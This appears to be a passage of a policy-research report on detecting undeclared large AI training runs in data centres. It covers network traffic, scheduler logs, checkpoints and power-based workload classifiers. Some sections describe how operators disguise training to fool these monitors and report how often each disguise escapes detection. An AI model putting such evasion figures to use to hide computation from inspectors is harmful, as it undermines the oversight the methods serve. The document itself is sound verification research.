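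Ordinary monitoring is also too slow. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports measurements from a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. During one job, the switches in one section of the cluster carried between 255 and 627 gigabytes a second to and from the machines, and the rate varied widely over a few seconds. A smaller job was running in the same section, and the switch counters could not separate the two. The cluster took readings only every 60 seconds, which smoothed away bursts shorter than a second. An inspector relying on such readings would see that the network was busy but miss much of the evidence that training was the cause.

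### Traffic inside a serving cluster

During inference, the chips first process the user's whole prompt at once, then generate the answer one token at a time. While processing the prompt, they store intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so they do not have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), prompt processing can keep a chip's arithmetic units fully busy, while token generation spends most of its time reading the parameters and the cache from memory.

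Token generation produces small, frequent messages. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports tests on a small cluster in which a model with 8 billion parameters needed 64 all-reduces per generation step, two for each layer. The messages ranged from 8 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, whereas even the small model in the table above exchanges 50 megabytes at a time during tensor-parallel training. For messages as small as those in token generation, network delay matters more than link capacity. Clusters that serve many users at once send larger messages because they combine tokens from many requests.

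Training alternates between calculation and communication at a fairly steady rate, which Kimpson and colleagues try to detect in a site's power draw. Inference has no fixed rhythm because a serving system adds and removes requests at every generation step.

Prompt processing looks much more like training, because it is essentially a forward pass. For Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for a 3,569-token prompt take up about 117 megabytes at each layer, so splitting a layer across chips produces exchanges as large as those in training. Prompts also make up most of the text that some services handle. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a trace from a large production service in which the median request had 3,569 prompt tokens and 50 output tokens. The researchers had scaled these lengths to fit a smaller model.

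Inference has no backward pass. If a model's layers are spread over a pipeline of chips, activations travel only forward, and only each newly chosen token returns to the first chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests network equipment that lets data flow only one way through the pipeline. This would probably require custom hardware, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get around it. Without such equipment, pipeline parallelism narrows the gap between training and inference traffic. Training sends about twice as much data per token as inference, because gradients return along the path that activations took.

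### Serving now loads the back-end network too

Many services now process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, because the two phases need different things from the hardware. The first group has to send the key-value cache to the second, and the cache is far larger than the text it came from. In Llama 3.1 405B, it takes about 516 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so the cache for a 3,569-token prompt is about 1.8 gigabytes. *NetKV* (2026) assumes links of 25 to 100 gigabits a second between machines in the same rack, which would move that cache in 0.15 to 0.6 seconds. Over the slower links it assumes between distant parts of a data centre, the transfer would take one to three seconds. A provider that wants to answer quickly therefore has good reason to buy the kind of fast network that training needs.

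Total inference traffic can come close to training traffic. At the speeds Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 128 chips would process about 40,000 prompt tokens a second. Sending every cache to other machines would take about 20 gigabytes a second, compared with 131 gigabytes of gradients for the same chips in training. That reduces the ratio of training to inference traffic from 1.5 million to about six. Models that compress their caches produce less traffic, and a service can leave some caches where they are. But *CALVO* (2026) describes services that also keep caches in spare memory across many servers and fetch them over the network when a new request uses the same document or instructions. It predicts that such network-heavy inference will become mainstream.

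Large mixture-of-experts models weaken the contrast further, because they need all-to-all exchanges in both training and inference. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts that uses eight for each token. To keep all the experts busy, a service has to process thousands of tokens together, and the exchanges grow with the number of tokens.

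DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 58 expert layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. Sending these numbers to eight experts and back in every expert layer, at two bytes per number, takes about 13 megabytes per token. By this estimate, a chip generating 1,000 tokens a second would send and receive a total of about 106 gigabits a second, over eight times the average gradient traffic per chip in the trillion-parameter example.

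Real systems can reduce this traffic by using smaller number formats, and *ExpertPlex* (2026) describes sending a token's data only once to a remote machine even if the token needs several experts there. A group of 64 chips also fits inside one of the 72-chip racks that Beam's developers used, so the exchange may never reach the network between racks. Training a mixture-of-experts model creates the same kind of traffic in both the forward and the backward pass, and adds the gradient exchange. The volume of back-end traffic is therefore poor evidence of training when a provider serves such models, and an inspector would have to look at message sizes, direction and timing.

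Meta (2026) now describes the network as critical both for training frontier models and for serving them, on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but gives no traffic figures for serving. The best production measurements all concern training, while most of the evidence on inference comes from small tests and calculations like those above, so it is hard to say how often a large serving job would resemble a training run to someone watching the network. The exchange of gradients between replicas still distinguishes training, since replicas that only serve users have no gradients to share, but training methods that exchange gradients less often would make this difference less visible.

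Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because much of the training run is itself inference. In the tests for *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 50–76% of the time in each step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and reports 49% and 58% in its own tests. The generating chips run the same software that companies use to serve customers, so for much of the run most of the chips may produce ordinary inference traffic. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the system must send the new parameters to the generating chips after every update, or they will continue with an outdated model. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, each full copy is 2 terabytes. A normal service also loads its parameters over the network, but can then use them unchanged until the provider replaces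 the model.

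## How a training job behaves over weeks

Scheduler records cover months, though in much less detail than the readings needed to recognise training traffic. They show which chips each job was allocated, when it started and stopped, and whether it failed. A large training run leaves a distinctive history in these records, although it rarely appears as one job lasting for weeks.

### Chips that start and stop together

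AI clusters generally use gang scheduling, which means a job waits until all the chips it needs are free. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) examines 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in total. If one part of a job failed on those clusters, the scheduler might have to stop the entire job and reallocate all its chips.

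Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips finish a step and exchange results before the next step begins, so the slowest chip sets the pace. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that waiting for slower chips slowed 42.5% of large pretraining jobs by at least 10% at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Each job had exclusive use of its chips while it ran.

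Large jobs also interrupt other jobs on the same cluster. On Meta's clusters, large jobs usually have high priority, and the scheduler stops smaller ones to make room for them. One 1,024-chip job failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google's scheduler avoids evicting the largest jobs, because they take so long to start, and evicts medium-sized ones instead. A large run on a shared cluster may therefore show up in other users' records as well as its own.

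A run that lasts for months usually consists of many shorter jobs. Meta's research clusters stop any job after seven days, so a 90-day run there would appear as at least 13 jobs. Failures split runs further. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months at Acme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre. Fewer than 5% of jobs there lasted more than a day, even though the laboratory was training models with over 100 billion parameters. An inspector who searched only for single jobs longer than a month would miss nearly every large run. To find these runs, the inspector would have to link jobs that follow one another within minutes on mostly the same machines.

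### Failures and restarts

The table below shows figures that companies have published for several long runs. The last column gives effective training time, the share of a run's time in which it makes progress. This is higher than utilisation because utilisation is below 100% even while a run is progressing.

| Run | Chips | Length | Interruptions | Average time between them | Effective training time |
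|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta, later recurring job | About 32,000 | About 74 days | 678 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | Three months | 175 | 12 hours | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion parameters | 9,600 | One month | 125 | 6 hours | Up to 97% |

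The Llama figures are in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers the later Meta job. The failure rate and number of failures it reports imply about 74 days of running, possibly spread over several runs, if each server held eight chips. Both ByteDance jobs are in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and their totals include 20 and 31 deliberate restarts by engineers.

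Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in both Meta cases. In the later job, the most common causes were faults in the chips' memory (23%) and in the connections between components inside a server (18%). Some failures produce no error message. *Mycroft* (2025) describes runs that halt because one exchange between chips gets stuck, which can leave the chips idle until someone finds the problem.

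How often a job fails is a clue to its size. On Meta's research clusters, a job on eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days before failing, and one on 1,024 chips for 7.9 hours. Kokolis and colleagues projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips. Most customers' jobs are small enough to finish before anything breaks, while a frontier run has to restart several times a day.

Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, nearly three times the frequency expected from the rate in their 32,000-chip job. Restarting the whole run took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. They changed the design so that a failure stops only one replica of the model, which runs on thousands of chips, while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 chips, this reduced the stall after each failure to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

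This improvement makes a run harder to recognise. In the older design, a single failed part halts every chip in the job at once, and they all resume together several minutes later, which few other workloads would do. In the newer design, the stall is shorter and most chips don't have to restart.

The speed of a long run also changes. ByteDance's engineers and hardware faults caused 28 separate starts in one 10-day run on about 1,000 chips. The engineers improved the code as they went, which raised utilisation by 25% and 58% over the two runs in the table. ByteDance also adds machines in the later stages of pretraining, when the model learns to handle longer texts. An inspector should therefore expect the length of a step, and sometimes the number of chips, to change during a run.

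### Checkpoints

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other numbers it needs to resume after a failure. The memory figures for Acme's models imply about 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take about 14 terabytes. A service that answers users reads a model's parameters from storage but has no reason to write them back, so large, repeated writes are a useful sign of training.

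The best interval between checkpoints depends on how long each one delays the job and how often the job fails. Kokolis and colleagues use a standard approximation:

best interval = √(2 × delay per checkpoint × average time between failures)

If a training job pauses for 5 minutes to save each checkpoint and fails every 1.8 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 33 minutes. With a pause of only 10 seconds, it is about 6 minutes. Checkpoints therefore have no standard rhythm that a detector could look for, although their size is still informative.

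Newer systems weaken this sign too. According to Wan and colleagues, earlier practice was to save to remote storage every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. ByteDance's system can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1%, because it keeps the copies in the memory of other machines in the same job. An inspector who watched only the storage system would miss these copies, though a careful developer would probably still send some to permanent storage.

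### Day and night

People use AI services more by day than at night. *RTP-LLM* (2026) shows this daily cycle in three Alibaba services over a week, and *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that daily and weekly patterns persisted for a year. *WarmServe* (2025) found regular peaks in several sets of records, including two from Microsoft's Azure cloud. A training run, by contrast, keeps its chips busy around the clock. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that its speed varies by 1–2% with the time of day because of changes in temperature.

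The daily cycle of inference is weaker in the chips' power draw than in the number of requests. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform at the Chinese company Ant Group that serves AI agents on more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but power draw fell only to 80%. Automated triggers started 36% of the agents' tasks, and these tasks were spread fairly evenly over the day. If agents take over more work, the daily cycle will probably become a poorer way to recognise inference.

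Providers also try to fill the hours when demand is low. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba lends idle chips to low-priority jobs and takes them back when demand rises. Doing this, and letting users release chips they do not need, raised the share of chips allocated to jobs from 68% to 93%. A whole site could be busy all night without any training, so the daily cycle is more useful for judging individual jobs than whole sites.

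Inference also tolerates failure much better than training does. Ant Group's platform runs over 1,000 separate copies of models, and if one copy fails, the rest can keep answering requests.

### How rare such jobs are in public records

Researchers study ordinary cluster use through traces, which are logs of jobs that operators release after removing confidential details. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* and Li and colleagues give the size of the main ones:

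| Trace | Year | Chips | Jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Philly | 2017 | 2,490 | 113,000 | 3 months |
| SenseTime Helios | 2020 | 6,416 | 3.4 million | 6 months |
| Alibaba PAI | 2020 | 6,742 | 1.3 million | 2 months |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory Acme | 2023 | 4,704 | 1.1 million | 6 months |
| Alibaba ASI | 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million | 6 months |

The first four clusters had fewer than 10,000 chips, so none could have run a job on more than 10,000. Meta's larger research cluster had 16,000, but no single job could have run there for a month because of its seven-day limit. Wongpanich and colleagues report job sizes in Google's fleet only in broad classes, from "small" to "extra-large".

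Only Alibaba's ASI trace comes from a cluster large enough to test how rare such a job is. Its biggest generative AI job used just over 2,000 chips and about 800,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 2,000 chips. A 30-day job on 10,000 chips would use 7.2 million chip-hours, nine times as many as Alibaba's job, and Grok 4's training used about 300 times as many as Alibaba's job. At most 15 jobs of 10,000 chips could have run on ASI at once, or about 90 over six months if each lasted a month. Even 90 such jobs, which would have filled the cluster, would have equalled fewer than one in 150,000 of the jobs recorded.

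The absence of such jobs is weak evidence that they are rare, because the trace leaves out the pretraining of the largest models, which Li and colleagues say usually happens on dedicated clusters. The Acme trace has the opposite gap, since it contains no services for users. None of these traces therefore shows a frontier run among the workloads of a full commercial cloud, where an inspector would have to find one.

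Large jobs are much easier to find by chip time than by job count. In one of Acme's two clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs but 94% of chip time, while the median job lasted two minutes. On Meta's research clusters, jobs on 4,000 chips were less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the computing. An inspector could therefore ignore most of the log and examine the few users and projects with the most chip time.

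They would still need to check what those chips were doing. In the ASI trace, users supply the job and model types, so a mislabelled job would appear under its false label. A job can also hold chips without using them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that 52.7% of 40 million execution records in the same trace never became ready to run, even though the scheduler had found a machine with enough chips.

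A commercial provider may have less information than these traces contain. If a tenant rents whole machines and runs its own scheduler on them, the provider sees one long rental and has to rely on the billing records and basic hardware data that Heim and colleagues describe.

### Legitimate jobs that look the same

A hidden frontier run looks most like an openly declared one. Lin and colleagues examined 3,079 pretraining jobs that used at least 128 chips at ByteDance between January and May 2024. About 110 of them, or roughly 22 a month, used at least 5,000 chips, although some were probably parts of the same run. Even a detector limited to jobs of that size would therefore mostly flag normal business.

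Recommender models took 27% of the training time on Alibaba's ASI cluster. Their training jobs follow the same cycle of calculation and exchange as a frontier run, save checkpoints and keep their chips busy at night. Size is often the clearest difference, since the heavy recommender jobs that Meta tested used no more than 256 chips.

Scientific simulations, such as climate models, can resemble training even more closely in a scheduler's records. They save checkpoints, and Wongpanich and colleagues describe them as tightly coupled calculations that need fast links and run for long periods. But a shared supercomputer's rules can limit the resemblance. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers Perlmutter, an American scientific supercomputer where most jobs are small and none may exceed 48 hours. A long simulation there would have to run as a series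 of jobs, as a long training run does on Meta's clusters.

Bulk inference, such as generating training data or testing models, can occupy many chips without following users' daily habits. On ASI, its activity drops at weekends, and 98.6% of it has low priority, so the scheduler can interrupt it. Only 5.9% of training has low priority. A supposed bulk inference job that always keeps its chips, and stops completely when one of them fails, would deserve a closer look.

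A large job is therefore evidence of concealment only if it conflicts with what the operator or tenant has declared. If a developer declares a training run but makes it larger than the rules allow, the pattern of restarts and checkpoints will look normal. The excess may still be detectable from the chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 160,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that held that many chips for that long but declared only 10^26 FLOP would have to explain why it had left so much of their capacity unused.

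## How well measurements can tell training from inference

Compute accounting cannot expose a training run that an operator has declared as inference, so an inspector must also determine what kind of calculation the chips are doing. A workload classifier is a program that judges this from telemetry (routine hardware readings such as power draw and memory use) or other signals. In 2026, researchers tested classifiers that use readings from the chip itself, a probe on its power cable, or a power meter for a whole site. The classifiers worked well on undisguised workloads and less well on disguised training. None of the tests came close to the conditions of a frontier run in a busy cloud.

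### What the classifiers pick up

Energy use can help distinguish training from inference, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. Inference needs only a forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this difference. In practice, energy is limited evidence because a power reading does not show how many tokens a chip has processed. A chip running inference on three times as much text can use as much energy as one that is training.

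The pattern of energy use over time is more helpful. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how chips that serve users switch rapidly between processing prompts (high power), generating tokens (lower power) and idling, in a mix that depends on what users request. A training job, by contrast, does nearly the same work in every step.

Memory use also differs. Every training step needs about the same amount, so a training job's memory use typically rises at the start and then stays level. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier measures how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds, how long it takes to level off, and whether power and memory use rise and fall together.

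The third clue is that power draw rises and falls with each training step. In synchronous training, the chips all draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues use published estimates that calculation fills 55–80% of each step and that power drops by about 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) describes much larger drops, with the power draw of big clusters falling by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. An ordinary cloud runs millions of small jobs that start at different times, so its total power draw changes slowly.

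This rhythm becomes clearer as a run uses more chips. On a single Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. Across many chips, the synchronised swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm is therefore 100 times larger relative to the fluctuations than it is on one chip.

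On a single chip, the most recognisable moment in training is the parameter update at the end of a step, which inference lacks. The chip's power draw dips briefly during the update because memory speed limits it, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

To recognise training, a classifier has to use changes in a chip's activity over time, because a single snapshot can look the same for training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, mostly image recognition and prompt processing, the ratio fell within the range typical of training.

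### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from Nvidia's monitoring software: how busy the chip and its memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving to and from the rest of the server. They took the readings once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chip. An earlier classifier, WAVE, relied on detailed performance counters that made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

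The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

The program summarises each 30-second window of readings in 166 numbers, which describe averages, variability and repeating patterns. A random forest, made up of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then predicts whether the chip was training. In the version meant for practical use, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power and memory use from the second forest's inputs, so that its result would depend on how the readings change.

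The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The test runs were separate from the runs used to build the classifier, but they included kinds of disguise that also appeared in those earlier runs. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the data used to build their classifier, its accuracy on that model was still at least 99.4%. But classifiers built from a single consumer GPU were often right less than half the time on data centre chips. A regulator would therefore need examples from several GPU models, though not from every one.

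Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between devising new ways to disguise training and improving the classifier, which produced 20 families of disguise. A classifier built only from undisguised work caught between none and all of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught all the training disguised that way.

An inspector also has to expect disguises that nobody has recorded before. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time, average detection was 95.2% for disguises devised without access to the classifier's inner workings, and 92.2% when those devised with such access were included. The study's widely quoted range of 43–87% comes from the two families devised with access. Keeping the classifier secret would not fully solve the problem, because detection was also only 59% for one of the simplest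 disguises.

These weak results all come from training on a single GPU. With several GPUs, the detection rate for unfamiliar disguises was at least 99.6%, which is encouraging because a frontier run always needs many chips. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, so it did not include the traffic between servers that a large run depends on.

A disguise can also raise power use outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under some disguises, because those disguises kept the main processor busy. An inspector who compares two kinds of measurement is therefore harder to fool than one who relies on either alone.

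The study leaves out much of what happens in a commercial cloud, including services that answer many users at once, chips from makers other than Nvidia, and training of models with more than 70 billion parameters. The results also assume that no one has falsified the chip's readings, which is reasonable when a provider is checking a tenant but a weak assumption when the provider is the suspect.

### A probe on the power cable

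Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in the power cables of one Nvidia H200 with a clamp-on probe, instead of using the chip's own readings. They sampled it 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of ordinary work included 510 of training and 170 of inference, using 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 250 of non-AI work. A classifier put about 97% of the recordings in the right class, even for models it had no examples of. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

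A slower probe can also work. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%. Nearly all of the signal was below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

Another 680 recordings contained training under four disguises. A classifier that had seen no examples of disguised training caught 30–100% of it, depending on the disguise and the model. When the classifier learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises and 48–88% for the other. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip during a parameter update raised the lower result to at least 98%, but it also caused some false alarms on new recordings.

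The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% for the four models whose slowdowns Gargiulo and Kulp report, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. At the upper end, a 90-day run would last nearly ten months, or would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time.

It is unclear how well these results would apply to a large run. Every training recording contained at least one full step, including the parameter update. With steps as long as Llama 3.1 405B's 6.2 seconds, a five-second recording could miss the update, so an inspector would have to record for longer. The inference recordings contained only prompt processing, the part of inference most like training. This made the test harder in one respect, but the study does not show how the classifier would label a service that also generates answers.

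### A power meter for the whole site

An inspector may not get access to individual chips, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated what a single meter on a site's power supply could reveal. To detect the rhythm of training steps, their program splits each five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly power varies at each rate between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Training produces a peak at the rate of its steps.

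The peak moves over time, because chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The program therefore searches for the strongest path through the pieces, with a penalty for jumping between rates:

score = (strength of the signal along the path − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of pieces

Researchers have used the same technique to follow faint tones in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. The program raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that alarms would occur in 1% of five-minute periods at a site that mainly ran inference.

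When runs were not disguised, the method detected every run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at one fixed rate, detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter can be basic, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so Rahman and Tajdari's readings would be too infrequent for this method.

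Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. In 43 of them, the program still detected training in at least 95% of the five-minute periods. The most effective disguise, which they tested separately, hid training in 73% of periods. With this disguise, the chips ran at full speed, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing. In an experiment, a 30-million-parameter model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A less effective version needed 267% more.

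With a 93% increase in compute, a run of Grok 4's size would need more than 300,000 H100s for 90 days instead of about 160,000, which would make it easier to find in other ways. The increase fell to 81% when the researchers tuned the training settings more carefully. But the test model was tens of thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, so the increase at frontier scale is unknown.

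A frontier run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can combine many five-minute periods. For each period, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent periods with a score at least as high. They then multiply a running total of evidence by

1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A score that only 1% of innocent periods reach multiplies the total by five, and a very ordinary score roughly halves it. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. If errors in different periods are independent, this threshold keeps the chance of ever flagging an innocent site below about 0.1%. Simulations of 2,000 days at innocent sites produced three false alarms.

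Under the most effective disguise, the test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all the rest looked so much like inference that longer observation would not have helped. Within six hours, the test caught every run that used the more expensive version of the disguise.

These results depend heavily on the simulation, which used no measurements from a real site because operators keep them private. The researchers based the simulated training on published data but had to devise the simulated inference themselves. They deliberately made inference noisy by treating it as one large service rather than many independent ones whose fluctuations would partly cancel. This probably made the test harder than necessary.

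Kimpson and colleagues probably made the test easier by assuming a large run. In most of their simulations, a single job drew 90% of the AI load, whereas a run of Grok 4's size would take only about a tenth to a fifth of any of the five largest sites. The method still worked when the run's share fell to 20%, but the rest of the load was then smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. A separate test with several classifiers succeeded when unrelated work made up half the load. They did not test a run that took a tenth or a fifth of a site otherwise busy with customers' inference.

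Large runs may also have slower rhythms than the simulation assumed. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step, or 0.1 to 1 cycle a second. The 6.2-second steps of Llama 3.1 405B repeat 0.16 times a second, which is below the range the program searches. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of the readings.

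Ordinary engineering could also weaken the signal. *EasyRider* proposes equipment that smooths the power swings of large training clusters before they reach the grid. A site could install such equipment for legitimate reasons, and a meter on the grid side would then show much smaller swings. To measure the original swings, the inspector would need a meter between the equipment and the chips.

### How much computing a power meter can rule out

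An inspector could also use power readings to check how much work the chips did, whatever kind of work it was. If a site used more energy than its declared work required, the excess might have gone to a hidden run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work could escape this check on an Nvidia A100.

The difficulty is that an arithmetic operation has no fixed energy cost. On the A100, the cost ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even in 16-bit arithmetic alone, it varied twofold with the data. An inspector therefore cannot tell exactly how much energy the declared work should have used. Hidden work has to stay within this margin of uncertainty, and it also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

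hidden operations ≤ uncertain energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

hidden operations ≤ free chip time × highest speed of the chip

The smaller of the two limits, energy and time, applies. More declared work widens the energy margin but leaves less free time. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The hardware may never reach this upper limit, but in tests the researchers did hidden work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of honest work. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit arithmetic, as serious training probably would, the upper limit falls to 66%.

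Extra checks can lower the limit a lot. If the inspector repeats the declared work on trusted chips to measure its energy use, the limit falls from 116% to 34%. It falls to 7.1% if the hidden work resembles the layers of a real language model rather than the operations that use the least energy, and to 5.9% if the inspector can also assume that the chip was active throughout. But repeating the work helps only if the inspector knows the original chip's clock speed, and no method for independently checking that speed is ready for use. If the inspector doesn't know the speed, the limit stays at about 100%.

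Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and left open how their result applies to a whole site. If the percentages stayed the same at that scale, 5.9% of Colossus 2 would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what a 90-day training run of Grok 4's size needs. 41% would be enough for more than three such runs. Energy totals alone therefore cannot rule out a frontier run at a large site, although they could limit its size if the extra checks became practical.

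An inspector can also measure a chip's activity by giving it a task and timing the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests several such tasks for cases in which the inspector trusts neither the chip nor its server. A chip that is already busy takes longer to answer, so the delay indicates how busy it is but not what it is doing. The paper does not claim that the method would withstand a determined cheat.

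### The missing test on a real cloud

Nobody has published a test of whether a classifier can find a large training run in a working commercial fleet. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, while a frontier run needs more than 100,000. None of the studies measured a single job on thousands of chips, or a site where such a job ran alongside many customers' work. Lack of data is part of the reason. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, notes that the recordings used in earlier studies are usually isolated or unreleased, and that public records of AI services list requests but not power.

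The closest thing to a test on a real fleet used network records instead of power measurements. *LLMPrism* reports that one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs was enough to identify 19 separate training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the users who ran them. The program groups chips that exchange data, then adds the other chips in the same servers. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified the type of parallelism behind every connection it examined. In another job of that size, it reconstructed the timing to within 0.3%.

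Nobody on the platform was hiding anything, and the method would presumably also group the chips of a large inference service. But it lets a provider work out the size of a job from the network, which would make it much easier to choose jobs to examine more closely.

### False alarms

When hidden runs are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 jobs, and 50 of them are hidden training runs. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari found, the classifier would flag 98.9% of the hidden runs, or about 49. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 99,950 jobs, which is about 3,060 false alarms.

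share of alarms that are real = 49 ÷ (49 + 3,060) = 1.6%

The inspector would have to investigate about 63 alarms for each hidden run found. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but about 62% of the runs they tested were training.

Fifty is also far too many for frontier runs, because fifty runs the size of Grok 4's would need about 8 million H100s at once, more than Google owned at the end of 2025. With only one hidden run, the inspector would face about 3,060 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

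A real cloud also runs openly declared training jobs, which the classifier would correctly flag, so it makes sense to apply the classifier only to jobs that the operator or tenant has declared as something else.

The inspector can remove most false alarms by first discarding jobs too small or too short to be a frontier run. If this leaves 500 jobs, including all 50 hidden runs, the classifier would raise about 14 false alarms and still catch 49 runs. The figure of 500 is an assumption and may be too high, since ByteDance ran about 22 pretraining jobs a month on at least 5,000 chips in early 2024. The method also assumes that each hidden run appears as one large job.

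The table below compares this filter with longer observation. The day-long rows use the 87% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues found against the most effective disguise. Those rates are for simulated sites rather than individual jobs, so the rows illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how well a real system would work.

| Method | Jobs examined | Hidden runs caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | The same share with one hidden run |
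|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second check | 100,000 | 49 | 3,060 | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 30-second check of large, long jobs | 500 | 49 | 14 | 78% | 6% |
| Day-long check | 100,000 | 44 | 100 | 30% | 0.9% |
| Day-long check of large, long jobs | 500 | 44 | Fewer than 1 | 99% | 64% |

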